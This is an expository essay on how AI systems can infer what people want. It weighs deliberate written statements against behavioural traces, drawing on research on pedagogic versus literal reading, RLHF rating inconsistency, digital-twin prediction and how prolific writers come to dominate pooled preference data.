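U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The proof takes three lines, one for each inequality:

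1. R₁ is by definition the best response to H₁, so with a pedagogic human it does at least as well as R₀.
2. H₁ is by definition an improvement on H₀ when the reader is R₀.
3. R₀ is by definition the best response to H₀, so with a literal human it does at least as well as R₁.

A literal reader with a pedagogic human therefore never does worse than a pedagogic reader with a literal human. Milli and Dragan conclude that the literal assumption is safer when nobody knows whether the person is literal or pedagogic. Their conclusion concerns the worst case: in the table, the literal reader's lower score is 0.775 and the pedagogic reader's is 0.75. The pedagogic reader would still do better on average if more than about one person in seven was teaching. The choice depends on how common teachers are and how serious mistakes would be.

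### A letter that never mentions privacy

Suppose the woman's essay about her parents runs to ten pages and never mentions privacy. Before reading it, the model assigned equal probability to her minding about privacy and not minding. Writers who don't mind never mention it. Literal writers who do mind mention it half the time, when it occurs to them, while pedagogic writers who mind always do. By the same calculation as for the grass, a literal reader becomes two-thirds sure that she doesn't mind, and a pedagogic reader becomes certain.

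Then a care company asks for her parents' medical records. The pedagogic reader shares them, while the literal reader checks with her first. Wrongly sharing medical records is much worse than wrongly staying off some grass, so that mistake scores −5 instead of 0. With that score, the pedagogic reader does better on average only if roughly nine in ten writers teach carefully enough to mention privacy whenever they care about it.

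Her silence about privacy might even suggest the opposite, since she may have left it out because she thought any decent carer would respect it. *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025), a paper on household robots, notes that people rarely give exhaustive instructions because they leave out what shared context can supply. Jeon and colleagues make a similar point about the instruction "Do not go into the water". A robot that stood still would be obeying it, but someone who wanted the robot to stand still would have said so. Linguists call this pragmatic reasoning, and it follows from treating a sentence as a choice among possible sentences. Its accuracy depends on how well the reader guesses what the writer took for granted.

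Incidental traces can help with these omissions. Shah and colleagues observe that people forget to mention many of their preferences because the world already satisfies them. In their main example, Alice tells a robot to go to a purple door but forgets to add that it should not break the vase on the way. The robot works out how she would have moved around the room under different preferences, and sees that the vase is still whole. That would be unlikely if she didn't care about the vase, so the robot walks around it. Similarly, a model would learn quite a lot from the locked filing cabinets and years of declined marketing forms of a woman who never wrote the word "privacy".

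Shah and colleagues tested the method's limits on small simulated grids. When the robot knew where Alice had started and the vase was far from any sensible route, the vase's survival was no evidence of what she wanted, and the robot broke it. In another test, a toy train was running and one of two batteries was missing. The robot could not tell whether Alice wanted the train to run or wanted to get rid of batteries. A vase that has survived for years is also better evidence of her wishes than one that has survived an afternoon.

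Traces and statements can also conflict. The preferences that Shah and colleagues infer from the state of a room usually favour keeping it as it is, while people usually give instructions to change something. Shah and colleagues add the two together with an adjustable weight, and suggest that the robot might do better to tell Alice about the conflict and ask. The options a person had explain some of these conflicts. A woman who has lived on a noisy road for ten years and writes that she longs for quiet is not contradicting herself if a noisy road was all she could afford.

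A statement can mislead in a new situation even when its writer included everything she thought of. Jeon and colleagues discuss earlier work on experts who write a reward function for a robot. The function is right for the situations the experts have in mind but fails in others. That work treats the function as evidence of what an expert wants, to be trusted mainly in the situations she considered. Similarly, an essay on caring for parents who are frail but lucid is weaker evidence of what its writer would want if one of them developed dementia.

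### What people did when they were told to teach

Everyone who writes deliberately for AI means to teach it something, so a pedagogic reading may seem natural. Milli and Dragan tested that reading on data that Mark Ho and colleagues had collected in 2016. Sixty people each moved across a grid of coloured tiles towards a goal worth 10 points, at two cents a point. Each of the three colours was either safe or lost the player 2 points per step, giving 2³ = 8 possible reward functions.

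One group played only for themselves. The experimenters told the other group that a learner would see their route and then play on a different grid, and that the learner's points would be added to their own. People in this second group often took routes that would have been pointless for someone playing alone, such as looping several times over safe tiles to show the learner that those tiles were safe. Milli and Dragan then had literal and pedagogic readers guess the reward function from each route.

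The pedagogic reader did badly with the people who played for themselves, as the theorem predicts. Surprisingly, the literal reader also did slightly better than the pedagogic one with the teaching group, though the difference was not statistically significant. Only 70.0 per cent of the people in the teaching group fitted the model of a teacher better than the literal model, which describes someone playing for herself. In the other group, 89.7 per cent fitted the literal model better.

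Part of the explanation seems to be that some of the supposed teachers were not teaching. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population in which only 70 per cent taught, the pedagogic reader's accuracy fell by about ten points to 90 per cent, while the literal reader's hardly changed. That drop is too small to explain the whole result, so real people must also have differed from the model in ways nobody has identified.

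Giving the pedagogic reader a more accurate model of people did not help. Milli and Dragan prove that a model can be better at predicting what people do but worse at inferring what they want. This can happen when the model is more accurate on behaviour that already shows what people want but does worse on ambiguous behaviour, where the reader needs help.

A writer, unlike someone showing a route on a grid, can simply state that the orange tiles are dangerous. On points that a letter covers explicitly, the two readings will usually agree. They differ over what it leaves out and what it stresses, and the experiment gives good reason for caution there. Its participants had clear instructions, were paid for teaching well and had only three facts to get across, yet about three in ten still behaved more like people playing for themselves. Someone writing an essay about her whole life could leave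 out far more by accident.

A model that can talk to the writer can ask about unclear points instead of inferring the answers. In a simulation by Jeon and colleagues, a learner gained most from full demonstrations of good behaviour at the start, and comparisons between two options became more useful later, for fine detail. A letter could serve as the demonstration, and the model could then ask a few narrow questions about whatever the letter left open.

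### How well language models do this

All of this describes an ideal reader, which updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, measured how far language models fall short of this ideal. They simulated 624 users, each with fixed preferences about a flight's departure time, length, number of stops and price. In each of five rounds, a model recommended one of three flights and then learned which one the user wanted.

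After five rounds, the ideal reader picked the right flight 81 per cent of the time. Eight language models scored between 37 and 58 per cent, compared with 33 for guessing, and most of them improved little after the first round. Human volunteers in the assistant's role reached 47 per cent. Asking a model to rate the user's preferences and then calculating the recommendation from those ratings generally worked better than asking for a recommendation directly. A developer could use the same method on a letter, and the writer could then check the ratings.

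Training helped a great deal. Three of the smaller models reached 68 to 76 per cent after learning to imitate the ideal reader's guesses, including the wrong ones. Training on the correct answers got them to only 53 to 62 per cent, perhaps because correct answers don't show how unsure a reader should be at each stage. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, examined the internals of one of these models. It made the same recommendation as the ideal reader 84 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the version trained on correct answers. Its middle layers encoded something like a set of beliefs about the user, and changing those beliefs partly changed its recommendations.

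Qiu and colleagues then replaced the simulated users with 500 real people. The untrained models did well from the first guess, apparently because most people want similar things, such as cheaper flights. A statement of preferences is therefore most useful to a model when the writer's preferences differ from the majority's.

The models in the flight experiments are much less capable than those of late 2026, but the problem remains. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) finds that language models still generally break Bayes' rule when they update their beliefs during a conversation, though they can manage complex updates with suitable tools. *PragReST* (2026) cites several studies in which models struggled with what speakers leave unsaid, and tries to fix this by having a model train itself on problems about what a speaker could have said instead. A model that reasons badly about omissions should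 probably not draw strong conclusions from a letter's silence about privacy, whichever reading of that silence is right in theory.

### Where the theorem stops

Milli and Dragan's theorem assumes that the human and the reader want the same outcome. That is a fair assumption when a woman tells her own assistant how she likes her tea, but it fails when writers compete for influence over something they share, such as the one night-time temperature a model sets for their whole block of flats.

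A formula in Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, makes the difference exact. It comes from psychological research on when people trust advice. A speaker chooses her words to bring about actions with a high joint reward:

joint reward = λ × listener's reward + (1 − λ) × speaker's reward

λ measures the speaker's benevolence, from 0 if she thinks only of herself to 1 if she thinks only of the listener. The theorem covers the case where the two rewards are the same and λ cancels out. If the rewards differ, the listener has to estimate λ and what the speaker stands to gain before deciding how far to believe her.

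Suppose half of the residents who want cool nights can't sleep in the heat and the other half only mildly dislike it. If everyone is honest, a letter about sleepless nights shows that its writer can't sleep. If everyone in the second half sends the same letter, it shows only that the writer wants cool nights, and the probability that she really can't sleep stays at 50 per cent. Exaggeration destroys the evidence about how much people care but leaves most of the evidence about what they prefer. It also hurts the resident who was telling the truth, because the model can't distinguish her letter from the exaggerated ones. A pedagogic reader is especially vulnerable to exaggeration, since it draws the strongest conclusions from what a writer chose to stress.

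This gives traces an advantage that the earlier sums left out. The guest who complained about a noisy hotel was not trying to influence a model. Wu and colleagues tested whether language models treat deliberate advice differently from such traces, using a game in which one player estimates how many more blue circles than yellow there are in a picture. A second player, who has a harder picture with the same answer, sees either the first player's advice or, by spying, the answer the first player gave. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both moved their estimates further towards spied answers than towards advice. They also moved further when the players shared a reward than when they were rivals. People in the original experiment had moved 34 per cent of the way towards advice and 37 per cent towards spied answers, so they discounted advice only slightly.

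The models also did well on short invented scenarios about people recommending products, which varied the speaker's closeness to the listener and her payment. GPT-4o's judgments had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the ideal listener, though the figure for DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, was only 0.33. When Wu and colleagues then tested three models on 300 real sponsored segments from YouTube videos, the correlations fell below 0.2. They were still at most about 0.3 when the models were told to consider the speaker's intentions and incentives.

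These models are old, and newer ones may do better. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) offers some evidence of a related weakness, reporting that models trained to be helpful and harmless attribute better motives to a whistleblower than people do. In most comparisons on the YouTube transcripts, the older models also followed the ideal listener less closely on the longest quarter than on the shortest, and people who write down their values for AI tend to write a lot.

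## How well people's own accounts reveal what they want

In the calculations above, one careful statement was worth three passing traces only because its β was assumed to be 3. Since 2024, several research groups have tested something close to that assumption by giving a language model a person's account of herself and measuring how well the model then predicts her answers or choices.

### What only a statement can supply

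Some of what people want doesn't show in their past behavior. A woman whose parents are still healthy has never had to choose a carer for them, so her purchases and hotel reviews reveal nothing about how she would want an AI to look after them. People also can't choose something nobody offers, so their choices can't show that they want it.

Statements can also give reasons. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) point out that a person who puts her career before her relationships makes the same choices whether she is ambitious or under pressure from other people. One honest sentence from her could explain which it is when a record of her choices doesn't. Reasons also help a model predict what she would want in new situations. If she says she looks after her health so she can be there for her children, a model can guess that she would hesitate over a treatment that kept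 her away from them for years.

A writer can also spend a month on a letter and throw away the first three drafts, whereas a click takes less than a second. All of this counts in favour of what people deliberately write about themselves, provided they can describe themselves accurately.

### Predicting people from interviews

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and their views on society. The participants then filled in surveys and played games for real money, and repeated both two weeks later. The researchers gave a language model some information about each participant and told it to answer as that person would. These figures come from the paper's 2026 revision, which used Claude Opus 5.5.

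| Basis for the prediction | Survey answers predicted correctly | Average error in the money games (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic details, such as age and race | 60.4% | 0.27 |
| A paragraph she wrote about herself | 59.7% | 0.27 |
| Her interview | 69.4% | 0.28 |
| Her answers to other survey questions | 69.3% | 0.29 |
| Her interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.29 |
| Her own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.21 |

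Predictions from demographic details alone were barely more accurate than giving everyone the most common answer, which would have got 59.3 per cent of the survey right. Using the interviews closed nearly half of the gap between the accuracy of the demographic predictions and how consistently people repeated their own answers two weeks later.

The paragraph people wrote about themselves is the closest thing here to a deliberate record of what they want, and it did no better than demographics. But it was short, and the instructions asked for background and personality, not values. Length probably doesn't fully explain the result, because the model still got 67.1 per cent right when the researchers randomly deleted 80 per cent of each interview, leaving about 1,300 words. An interviewer may help mainly by raising subjects that a writer would not think to include.

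In the money games, players made choices such as how much of a sum to share with someone else. Interviews and surveys did not improve these predictions at all, and a guess of the average choice did about as well (an error of 0.28). Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture how people see themselves and the values they express, but miss how they behave when money or reputation is at stake. (Three of the researchers have since founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of people.)

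Later tests of these simulations, often called "digital twins", were less encouraging. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions. They ran 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on topics from hiring algorithms to sharing misinformation, and compared each twin's answers with the person's. On a scale where a perfect match scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.629, the twins scored 0.748. Twins given only demographic details scored 0.746, and a model given no information about the person scored 0.734.

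The 500 answers were more useful for telling people apart. The average correlation between the twins' answers and people's own was 0.20, compared with 0.15 for demographics and 0.08 for no information. Correlation can improve without the guesses getting closer to people's actual answers. Suppose two people rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 on a seven-point scale. A model that guesses 3 for both and a model that guesses 3 and 5 are each off by one point per person, but only the second puts the two people in the right order. A model might similarly learn from a letter that its writer cares about privacy more than most people do, and still misjudge how much she cares.

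The twins' answers were also closer to those of the model given no information than to those of the people they represented. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) similarly reports that when models estimate personality from a person's own text, their estimates mostly stay near the population average, with GPT-4 a partial exception. Evidently, a model given a long account of someone can still answer as a typical person would.

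Park and colleagues found the same problem when their model had only demographic details, but not when it had both the interview and the survey answers. The newer model may explain some of this difference, although Peng and colleagues tried several other models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and none did much better. The choice of questions probably matters more. Park and colleagues removed survey questions that duplicated the interview, but the two still shared many subjects, such as work, family and religion. The studies by Peng and colleagues often covered subjects that the original 500 questions did not.

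Su, Liu and Hu (2026), in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, studied decisions about values. Forty-six adults typed answers to an AI interviewer for about an hour, then said what they would do in 25 dilemmas that had no correct answer. GPT-5 correctly predicted 40.0 per cent of their answers with the full transcripts and 39.2 per cent with no information about the person. Guessing that each person would choose what most of the others chose was right 40.7 per cent of the time. The sample was small, but big enough to make it unlikely that the transcripts improve accuracy by more than about three points.

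Su and colleagues then used a second model to look for the cause. For 85 per cent of the wrong predictions it examined, it found nothing in the transcript that favoured the person's choice over the alternatives. In a separate check, without access to anyone's answers, the model found relevant evidence in about half of all cases. In those cases, the option the evidence favoured matched the person's choice only 35 per cent of the time, while the majority's answer matched it 48 per cent of the time. The transcripts did help GPT-5 predict people's personality types. Su and colleagues conclude that such interviews "elicit traits, not decision policies".

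A woman who writes that a carer should tell her father the truth about a diagnosis, even when it will upset him, has given a policy that a model could follow, whereas writing that she is compassionate and believes in dignity only describes her traits. In the transcripts, the second model found an explicit statement about the kind of situation in question in only 9 of 782 cases, too few to show how well such statements predict what people choose. Letters may be more informative, since a writer can directly address the decisions she cares about.

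### Predicting people from what they did

Past behaviour seems to predict further behaviour of the same kind better than people's own accounts do. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation*, used the browsing records of Amazon shoppers, including products they saw and passed over, to write a profile of each shopper. Claude Opus 4.6 predicted a shopper's exact next action 25.7 per cent of the time with these profiles, 19.1 per cent with no profile, and 17.1 per cent with profiles based on interviews and personality tests. Some of the difference between the two kinds of profile may come from their format, because the behavioural profiles described particular shopping episodes while the others mostly summarised traits.

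The model predicted shoppers' personalities poorly from their browsing records. Across 46 shoppers, the correlation between predicted and actual scores averaged about 0.10, which could easily be chance. Simpler methods did worse because the model fell back on stereotypes, such as assuming that a careful shopper must be an anxious introvert.

*Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions (2026)* reports something similar about surveys on privacy. People's answers about what they do predicted their other behaviour better than their answers about their attitudes. These were all self-reports, so the result suggests that a letter could be more useful if its writer included some of what she has done. A model might learn more from how she handled her grandmother's last year than from her principles about old age.

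People's answers generally predict their other answers much better than they predict their actions, and their actions are likewise much better at predicting other actions than answers. This doesn't settle whether a value learner should try to predict answers or actions. The man who regrets his nightly dessert could write a letter that completely fails to predict what he orders but accurately describes what he wants.

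### Opinions made up on the spot

Predictions can also fail because there is no settled preference to predict. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that on several political issues, people's answers at different times were only weakly related. Many respondents apparently had no opinion but answered anyway. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that the same thing happens in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method of training models on human ratings.

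A rating may express a real preference, or it may be a non-attitude, a constructed preference or a measurement artefact. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no preference. A constructed preference is one the person forms while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind, so different wording can produce a different answer. A measurement artefact is a rating that results from a fault in the task or from the person misreading it.

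The same person can give very different scores to identical or nearly identical text. One rater saw an exchange in which a user typed "Hello" and the model offered to help three times, and scored it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Another gave a request for instructions on sabotaging a nuclear reactor the maximum harm score of 100, and gave a reworded version 0. In PRISM, the dataset containing the "Hello" exchange, about 20 per cent of near-identical pairs rated by the same person got scores at least 15 points apart.

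Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in PRISM where a rater had scored identical content very differently. They classified 57 per cent as non-attitudes and 32 per cent as constructed preferences. These percentages cover only the inconsistent ratings, so they don't mean that most ratings reflect no real view. Inconsistency still affected the aggregate results. In PluriHarms, the dataset with the reactor requests, the less consistent half of raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower than the rest. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of the prompts.

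Carelessness is a simpler explanation for the inconsistencies, and it surely accounts for some of them. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies also appeared among people who passed attention checks, and that they varied with the wording and subject of the prompt. They leave open whether removing inconsistent raters, or giving their answers less weight, would produce a better model.

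People who volunteer a letter avoid part of this problem because they can skip subjects on which they have no view, whereas a rater has to give even the "Hello" exchange a score. But a letter-writer who tries to cover everything will probably reach questions she has never considered, such as how an AI should treat people born in a thousand years. She may form an opinion as she writes, and in the polished letter it will look as settled as a conviction she has held for thirty years.

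### Slogans

Other statements are stable but hard to interpret. Edelman and colleagues note that when people describe their values in free text, they often write political slogans. "Abolish the Police" and "Family Values" can be signs of loyalty to a political side, or shorthand for a considered position on public safety or the welfare of children. The slogan alone doesn't show which, and whoever decides how to interpret it gains influence over what the model does. Even a sincere, harmless principle can be too vague to use. For example, one exercise in which people collectively wrote rules for an AI produced "The AI should be fun".

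Edelman and colleagues favour interviews that look for the reasons behind people's slogans. In their main example, an interviewer asks how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Participants might start with "pro-life" or "pro-choice". The interviewer then asks what they would consider when choosing an answer for her, such as whether it is kind or supportive, and records those criteria as their values.

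These interviews could produce much better evidence than a list of slogans, but they could also distort what people mean. If someone writes "pro-life" and means exactly that, an interviewer who turns it into "compassion" has discarded the part she cared about most. Edelman and colleagues warn that after a long conversation with an AI, it is hard to separate what a user wants from suggestions the user merely accepted, and this problem applies to their own interviews too.

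Some evidence suggests that interviews reveal what people want better than forms do. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), people who talked to an interviewer about what they wanted to see preferred the resulting feed to a baseline feed 48 per cent of the time, and the baseline 29 per cent of the time. People who filled in a structured form preferred the resulting feed 33 per cent of the time and the baseline 28 per cent of the time, a difference that could be due to chance.

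### Clicks that people disown

Traces of people's behaviour avoid the problem of slogans and flattering self-descriptions, but they have serious faults of their own. These are easiest to see on social media, where companies often rank posts by predicting what each user will reply to, share or linger over. This treats attention as a revealed preference, meaning a wish inferred from behaviour.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared what Twitter's algorithm showed users with what those users said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm had selected and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They then asked users whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

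The algorithm's selection was angrier than the plain chronological list, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostile to the user's political opponents, by 0.24. Users rated it slightly better overall (0.06) but rated its political tweets worse (−0.18). Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site when the algorithm was on. A model trained only on that extra time would wrongly predict that users wanted the political tweets they were getting.

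Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each user's twenty or so tweets by the user's stated wishes. The new selection was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it had fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the user's own. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. The pool was small, and the algorithm had chosen half of it, so a wider choice might have given a different result. Still, people who stop to think about what they want do not necessarily ask for something more fair-minded. If a user wants a one-sided selection, her answers are good evidence of that. Whether a platform should give it to her depends on aggregation weight, which is how much her wishes should count when combined with other people's.

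People's explanations of their own clicks are useful too. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, interviewed 20 young Americans who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. Participants tended to blame the ranking algorithm. When they designed a feed for an imaginary person, they chose more reliable sources and found the result more satisfying. The researchers had excluded people whose behaviour matched what they said they wanted, so the study can't show how common the mismatch is. They used an imaginary person partly to make participants less likely to choose reliable sources just to look good, but this may also have led participants to choose what they thought somebody else should read.

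People's behavior also depends on what they are offered. In the field study in *Compass* (2026), one system gave users more of the videos they had asked to see than a baseline system did. Those users also spent a larger share of their viewing time on such videos. Their earlier viewing might well have understated their interest because the feed had offered so little of what they wanted.

### Using one source to check the other

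Records of what a person has done predict her choices better than her statements do when the choice and circumstances are familiar and she would stand by what she did last time. Her grocery orders, for example, probably show what she eats more accurately than her own description does. Her statements are the better guide when she has never faced the choice, when the option she wanted was missing, or when she regrets her habits. Statements are least reliable on subjects where one answer sounds more admirable, and on questions she first considered while writing.

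When a model has both people's statements and records of their behaviour, it can use the statements to estimate how well each kind of behaviour shows what they want. Suppose a woman has watched 100 angry political clips and 100 gardening videos. When asked about ten of each, she says she would like more like nine of the gardening videos but only two of the political clips. The model can then estimate that she welcomed about 90 of the gardening videos and about 20 of the political clips, though ten answers about each kind give only a rough rate. Milli and colleagues mention an existing ranking method based on a similar idea, which uses passive behaviour only to the extent that it agrees with what people say they want and helps to predict it.

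The model can also check what people say about themselves against records of their behaviour. It could use a letter to predict behaviour it has not yet looked at, for example that the writer declines marketing forms and books quiet hotels. If her records confirm most of these predictions, the model has some reason to trust her on points it cannot check. That reason is fairly weak, because people can describe their habits accurately and still be wrong about how they would act under pressure. A failed prediction does not necessarily mean the letter was wrong, since she may have had few options.

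Ghafouri and colleagues suggest further tests that need no behavioural record, including whether an answer stays the same over time and when the wording changes. A writer could make the first test easy by dating her letter and writing a new one a year later without rereading the old one. If a wish appears in only one letter, she may have changed her mind or never held the wish firmly, and the model could ask her which.

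The model should also check that what the person wrote is relevant to the decision. In the study by Su and colleagues, choosing an option based on loosely related remarks worked less well than assuming the person would do what most people did. If the woman's essay describes her love for her parents at length but never mentions whether they should move into a nursing home, the model should ask her. If it can't, what most people in her position choose is probably a better guess than anything it could infer from the essay.

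## How prolific writers come to outweigh others

Loudness bias is the tendency of a learning method to favour people who produce more text or feedback, regardless of how many of them there are. If a woman writes two hundred essays about how an AI should treat her, the worst outcome for a model that serves only her is repetition. But if a model serves a whole town and learns from everybody's text in one pool, her essays will outweigh the few remarks her neighbours have left. This can happen without any developer intending it, because it follows from the usual way of learning what people want.

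### One reward function for a whole town

The council of a hypothetical town of 1,000 people is setting up a public AI assistant. Under option A the assistant volunteers advice, and under option B it answers only what people ask. Ten residents write directly for AI, and eight of them favour A. The other 990 leave one text each, such as a complaint about a pushy salesman, and 30 per cent of them (297) favour A. For simplicity, every text reflects the option its author really favours. Counting each person once, A has 305 supporters out of 1,000, or 30.5 per cent.

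Now let a learner assume that everybody shares a single reward function, in which A is better than B by some amount Δ (negative if B is better). In the choice formula from Jeon and colleagues, a signal with reliability β favours A with probability

σ(βΔ) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−βΔ))

The learner multiplies together the probabilities of all the signals it has seen, from everyone, and looks for the Δ that makes the product largest. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the slope of that sum is

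Σ nᵢ × βᵢ × (sᵢ − σ(βᵢΔ))

where nᵢ is the number of signals from person i and sᵢ is the share of them that favour A. Each person pushes the estimate up or down, and it settles where the pushes cancel out. The bracket can never be larger than 1, so what lets one person push much harder than another is nᵢβᵢ, the number of her signals times their reliability. The pool has in effect given each person an aggregation weight of nᵢβᵢ, although nobody chose it.

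If β is the same for every signal, the pushes cancel when σ(βΔ) equals the share of all documents that favour A. If each prolific writer contributes n documents, that share is (8n + 297) ÷ (10n + 990).

| Documents per writer | Documents for A | All documents | Share for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 305 | 1,000 | 30.5% |
| 50 | 697 | 1,490 | 46.8% |
| 66 | 825 | 1,650 | 50.0% |
| 200 | 1,897 | 2,990 | 63.4% |

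Once the writers have produced more than 66 documents each, the town appears to have a majority for A, though seven in ten residents favour B. A weekly blogger writes two hundred posts in only about four years. Writers who write clearly need fewer documents. If each essay has a β of 3 and each trace a β of 1, as in the earlier example of the careful statement, 22 essays each are enough for a tie.

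The learner will also be far too confident. It treats the town as one person who has chosen A 1,897 times and B 1,093 times, and it cannot represent the possibility that the choices came from different people who disagree. If β is 1 and the learner only has to decide which option is better by one unit of reward, its odds for A are e⁸⁰⁴ to 1.

Prolific writers distort the result only if their views differ from those of people who write less. If three of the ten prolific writers favoured A, matching the share among everyone else, the pool would show 30 per cent however much they wrote. Even then, the pool would be less informative than it looks. By a standard formula for surveys with unequal weights, 2,990 documents, including 200 from each of the ten, are about as precise as a poll of 22 people.

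Pooling is reasonable when people want the same thing. If the question were whether the assistant's text is too small to read, it would hardly matter who complained, as long as the complaints were independent. But pooling goes wrong on questions where people differ.

### What pooled ratings add up to

Developers who train on human ratings usually pool them in much this way. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rating but is missing from the training data, such as the rater's identity. They prove that when hidden context leads raters to disagree, the standard method ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often people prefer it to another option, averaged over all the other options.

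Borda count does not account for how much people care. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on customer feedback, and most of the customers come from well-off families. These students would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, an American grant for students from low-income families. With invented numbers, 80 students each lose 1 unit by seeing the information and 20 each gain 10. Showing it gives a net gain of 200 − 80 = 120 units, but 80 per cent of the ratings are against it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. They prove that no method can always recover people's average reward from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

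Each rating also counts separately, so a rater who supplies two hundred of them gets two hundred votes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) similarly argues that a model trained on pooled labels from an unrepresentative group of contractors follows "an implicit aggregation rule, not society's preferences".

Training then exaggerates small differences. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, consider two groups of almost equal size. The standard method, in its simplest form, always gives the answer that the slightly larger group prefers, so a tiny change in the data can reverse the model's behaviour. In the town, going from 65 to 67 documents per writer raises A's share from 49.8 to 50.2 per cent, which would turn an assistant that never volunteers advice into one that always does.

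Kim and colleagues propose that a model should give each group's favourite answer with a probability roughly in proportion to the group's size. They estimate the possible sizes from the comparisons, without knowing who belongs to which group, and they limit how much a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. This makes the outcome less abrupt, but prolific writers still count for more because the sizes are estimated from the pooled data. With 200 documents per writer, the assistant would volunteer advice about 63 per cent of the time. The researchers also treat a group's size as fixed when they set their limit, but a prolific writer inflates her group's estimated size. Every extra document gains her side a little under this rule, whereas most extra documents gain it nothing under the standard rule.

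A learner can at least detect that people disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues changed the standard method so that it estimates a range of scores for each answer. They tested it on ratings from people who had judged either how helpful or how harmless answers were. The answers themselves could explain 0.89 of the variation for the helpfulness ratings and 0.77 for the harmlessness ratings, but only 0.53 when the two sets were mixed. The method detected the conflict without a record of which instructions each rater had followed. It would also detect the town's disagreement about advice, but not whether the dissenters were ten people or six hundred.

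### Why removing duplicates is not enough

Deleting repeated text, which developers already do for other reasons, is an obvious remedy. It works against a writer who posts the same essay 200 times, but not against one who writes 200 different essays. If half of each writer's essays are near-copies, 100 each remain after deletion, and 55.1 per cent of the pool is still for A.

Removing duplicates can even make things worse, because people who write little tend to sound alike. A complaint of a few words leaves little room for originality. If every wording of a trace is shared by nine residents, the filter counts nine people who agree as one, leaving only 33 traces for A and 77 for B. The writers' essays are all distinct, so none are removed. Eight essays from each writer are then enough to produce a majority for A, compared with 67 before.

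*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) studies a similar-sounding but different problem. Its near-duplicates are answers that people rate, such as two descriptions of Paris that differ by an adjective, rather than people or texts by the same person. Extra copies matter because the standard method scores each answer by its average win rate against the others. Suppose a description about romance beats one about art 60 per cent of the time and one about food 70 per cent, while art beats food 80 per cent of the time. Romance then averages 65 per cent and art 60. Adding two more copies of the food description puts art ahead, 70 per cent to 67.5, even though nobody has changed their mind.

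Procaccia and colleagues prove that the standard method is not robust to such copies, and they offer a weighted method that is. It weights each answer by the share of all possible answers that lie closer to it than to any other answer in the data. A near-copy therefore mostly splits the original's weight and barely changes the weights of other answers. In their case study, a language model wrote descriptions of Paris and played three types of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Adding near-copies moved the top score from romance to art under the standard method, while scores under the weighted method stayed about the same.

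This would stop a campaign from winning by flooding the data with variants of an answer. It would not protect against a prolific rater, because the theory assumes that each comparison comes from a person drawn at random, with everyone equally likely. A second copy of an answer adds hardly any information, but giving less weight to similar texts by different people would bring back the trouble with the nine residents, because two people who agree would count for little more than one.

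### Counting each person once

If the learner knows who wrote what, it can limit each person directly. These are the results for the town with 200 documents per writer:

| Rule | Share for A |
|---|---|
| Pool every document | 63.4% |
| Remove near-copies, leaving 100 essays per writer | 55.1% |
| Use at most five documents per person | 32.4% |
| Average each person's documents, then average the people | 30.5% |

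A cap on each writer's text discards some of it, including essays that might have settled another question, while averaging each writer's essays uses all of them. A writer who favours A in 150 essays and B in 50 contributes three-quarters of a vote to A and a quarter to B, and she still has only one vote in total if she writes more.

Developers can arrange equal contributions most easily when they recruit the raters themselves. *Whose Preferences?* (2024), a study of how people judge fairness, collected new labels partly to control each rater's influence, because raters in an earlier project had not all been asked for the same number of labels. The dataset combining the new and old labels could not include raters' education or whether they were LGBTQ+, because the older dataset lacked that information.

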